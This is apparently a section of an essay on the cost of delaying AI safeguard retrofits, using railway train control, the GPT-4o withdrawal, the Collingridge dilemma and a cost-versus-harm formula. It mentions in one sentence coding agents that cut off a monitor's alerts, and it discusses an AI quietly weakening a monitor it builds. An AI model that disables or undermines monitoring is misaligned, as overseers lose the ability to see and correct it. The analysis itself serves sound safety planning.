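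We can't tell from the published estimates whether waiting made PTC more expensive, because nobody built the same network with PTC from the beginning. An earlier start would have meant using older and less capable electronics, and might have meant replacing them by now. PTC also has running costs, which GAO's *Positive Train Control Costs* found hard to determine for commuter railways, partly because some railways don't track staff time spent on the system. An AI company will have the same trouble determining its running costs if it doesn't record who reviews its monitor's alerts.

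PTC is a poor guide to the price of putting a filter around a chatbot, which involves no track and few outside companies. It is a better guide for agents that work across many firms. If the shop's agent deals with agents from 40 couriers, a shared safety check won't work fully until all 40 couriers have installed it.

### Users who depend on the old behaviour

Software can become harder to change in a different way, as people get used to how it behaves. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. GPT-4o had been available for about 15 months. Many users protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to let paying customers choose GPT-4o again. Sam Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

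OpenAI was replacing a product, not adding a safeguard, but the reaction is relevant to retrofits that change a model's behaviour. Many users valued GPT-4o's warmth and encouragement, though OpenAI had already been forced to withdraw one update that flattered people too much. When a company tries to remove a harmful tendency, some customers may want to keep it, perhaps including those it harms most. The company then has to choose between annoying them, running two models at once, and leaving the fault in place.

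Dependence on a model plausibly grows as more people build habits around it, but it can also fade. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Some people protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. The percentage understates the demand, because customers who didn't pay couldn't choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% is hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

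How a company makes the change also affects how much users complain. In August, users lost the model without warning, whereas in January they had two weeks' notice and had already spent months with its successors. The shop could likewise reduce complaints by telling customers about a new refund delay before it starts.

### The case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

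The second half of Collingridge's dilemma supports acting early, but the first half implies that early safeguards may address the wrong danger. His example was the car. In the first years of motoring, a British royal commission considered dust from unsurfaced roads one of the main problems. If the government had spent heavily on controlling dust, it would have been no better prepared for traffic deaths, exhaust fumes or congestion.

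Surprises of this kind have already happened with AI. OpenAI's staff, for example, discovered how persistent their long-running model was only by using it. If the shop had designed its safeguards before launch, it might have spent its whole budget on stopping rude replies.

Safeguards can also get cheaper, as Anthropic's filter did. A company that waited for the second version would have saved money, as long as nothing went wrong in the meantime. But Anthropic developed the cheaper version by building the first and studying how it failed. The shop can wait for somebody else to do this work, but nobody will do it if every developer waits.

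A more ambitious version of the argument is that future AI will do most of the retrofit work. Models already write training examples for filters and investigate alerts from monitors. A better model might read all of the shop's code, find every connection to the refund tool, and add the missing checks in an afternoon, which would replace the 133 hours of work with a few hours of review.

Relying on AI for future retrofits could well work for routine engineering, but it is riskier for safeguards against the AI systems themselves. The owner needs some way to check that the new monitor works and that the AI that built it hasn't weakened it. OpenAI's coding agents were doing a fairly simple job when they cut off a monitor's alerts. An owner who plans to rely on AI for later retrofits therefore needs some monitoring in place before then.

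Wallich and Douglas's containability test limits all these arguments. Learning from use is reasonable only when the harm can be contained, so the shop can wait to deal with confusing answers about delivery times, but not with refunds.

Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that are easy to correct later. For an AI system, this means paying early for whatever makes later retrofits possible, even before anyone knows which dangers they will have to address. The shop could store complete trajectories, send every action through one gateway, write down what each tool is for, and keep a working copy of the previous version.

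If the shop delays building the check, it could still avoid the risk by turning off the refund tool until the check is ready.

### Adding up the cost and the harm

The total cost of waiting has two parts, which can move in opposite directions:

total cost after *t* months = *R*(*t*) + *H* × *t*

Here *R*(*t*) is the price of the retrofit in month *t*, and *H* is the average harm per month until then. Suppose the shop's retrofit would cost €8,000 today, or about 133 hours at €60 an hour. The table shows the total if the shop waits a year, under different assumptions about price and harm.

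| Price of the retrofit | Price after a year | Total with harm of €100 a month | Total with harm of €1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 3% a month | €5,551 | €6,751 | €23,551 |
| Stays the same | €8,000 | €9,200 | €26,000 |
| Rises 3% a month | €11,406 | €12,606 | €29,406 |

If the harm is €1,500 a month, waiting is a bad decision whether the price of the retrofit rises or falls. The direction of the price affects the decision only when the harm is small. If the harm is small and the price keeps falling by 3% a month, the shop would do best to wait about two and a half years, because until then each month of waiting saves more on the retrofit than it adds in losses.

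Tesla could deliver its update cheaply, but at least 13 fatal crashes happened first. The railways' equipment was enormously expensive and cost much more than the accidents during the first ten years. In Tesla's case, the crashes mattered far more than any change in the price of the retrofit.

The formula leaves out harm to other people unless the owner chooses to count it. If the shop's assistant reveals a customer's address to a violent former partner, the shop may pay nothing. An owner that counts only its own losses will therefore wait too long to retrofit.

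The average harm from waiting can also come from rare, large losses. Suppose a missing safeguard creates a 1% chance each month of losing €200,000. The average loss is €2,000 a month, enough to justify an €8,000 retrofit immediately. Yet the chance of a whole year without any loss is 0.99¹², or about 89%, so most owners who waited a year would be unharmed and could easily conclude that waiting had cost them nothing.
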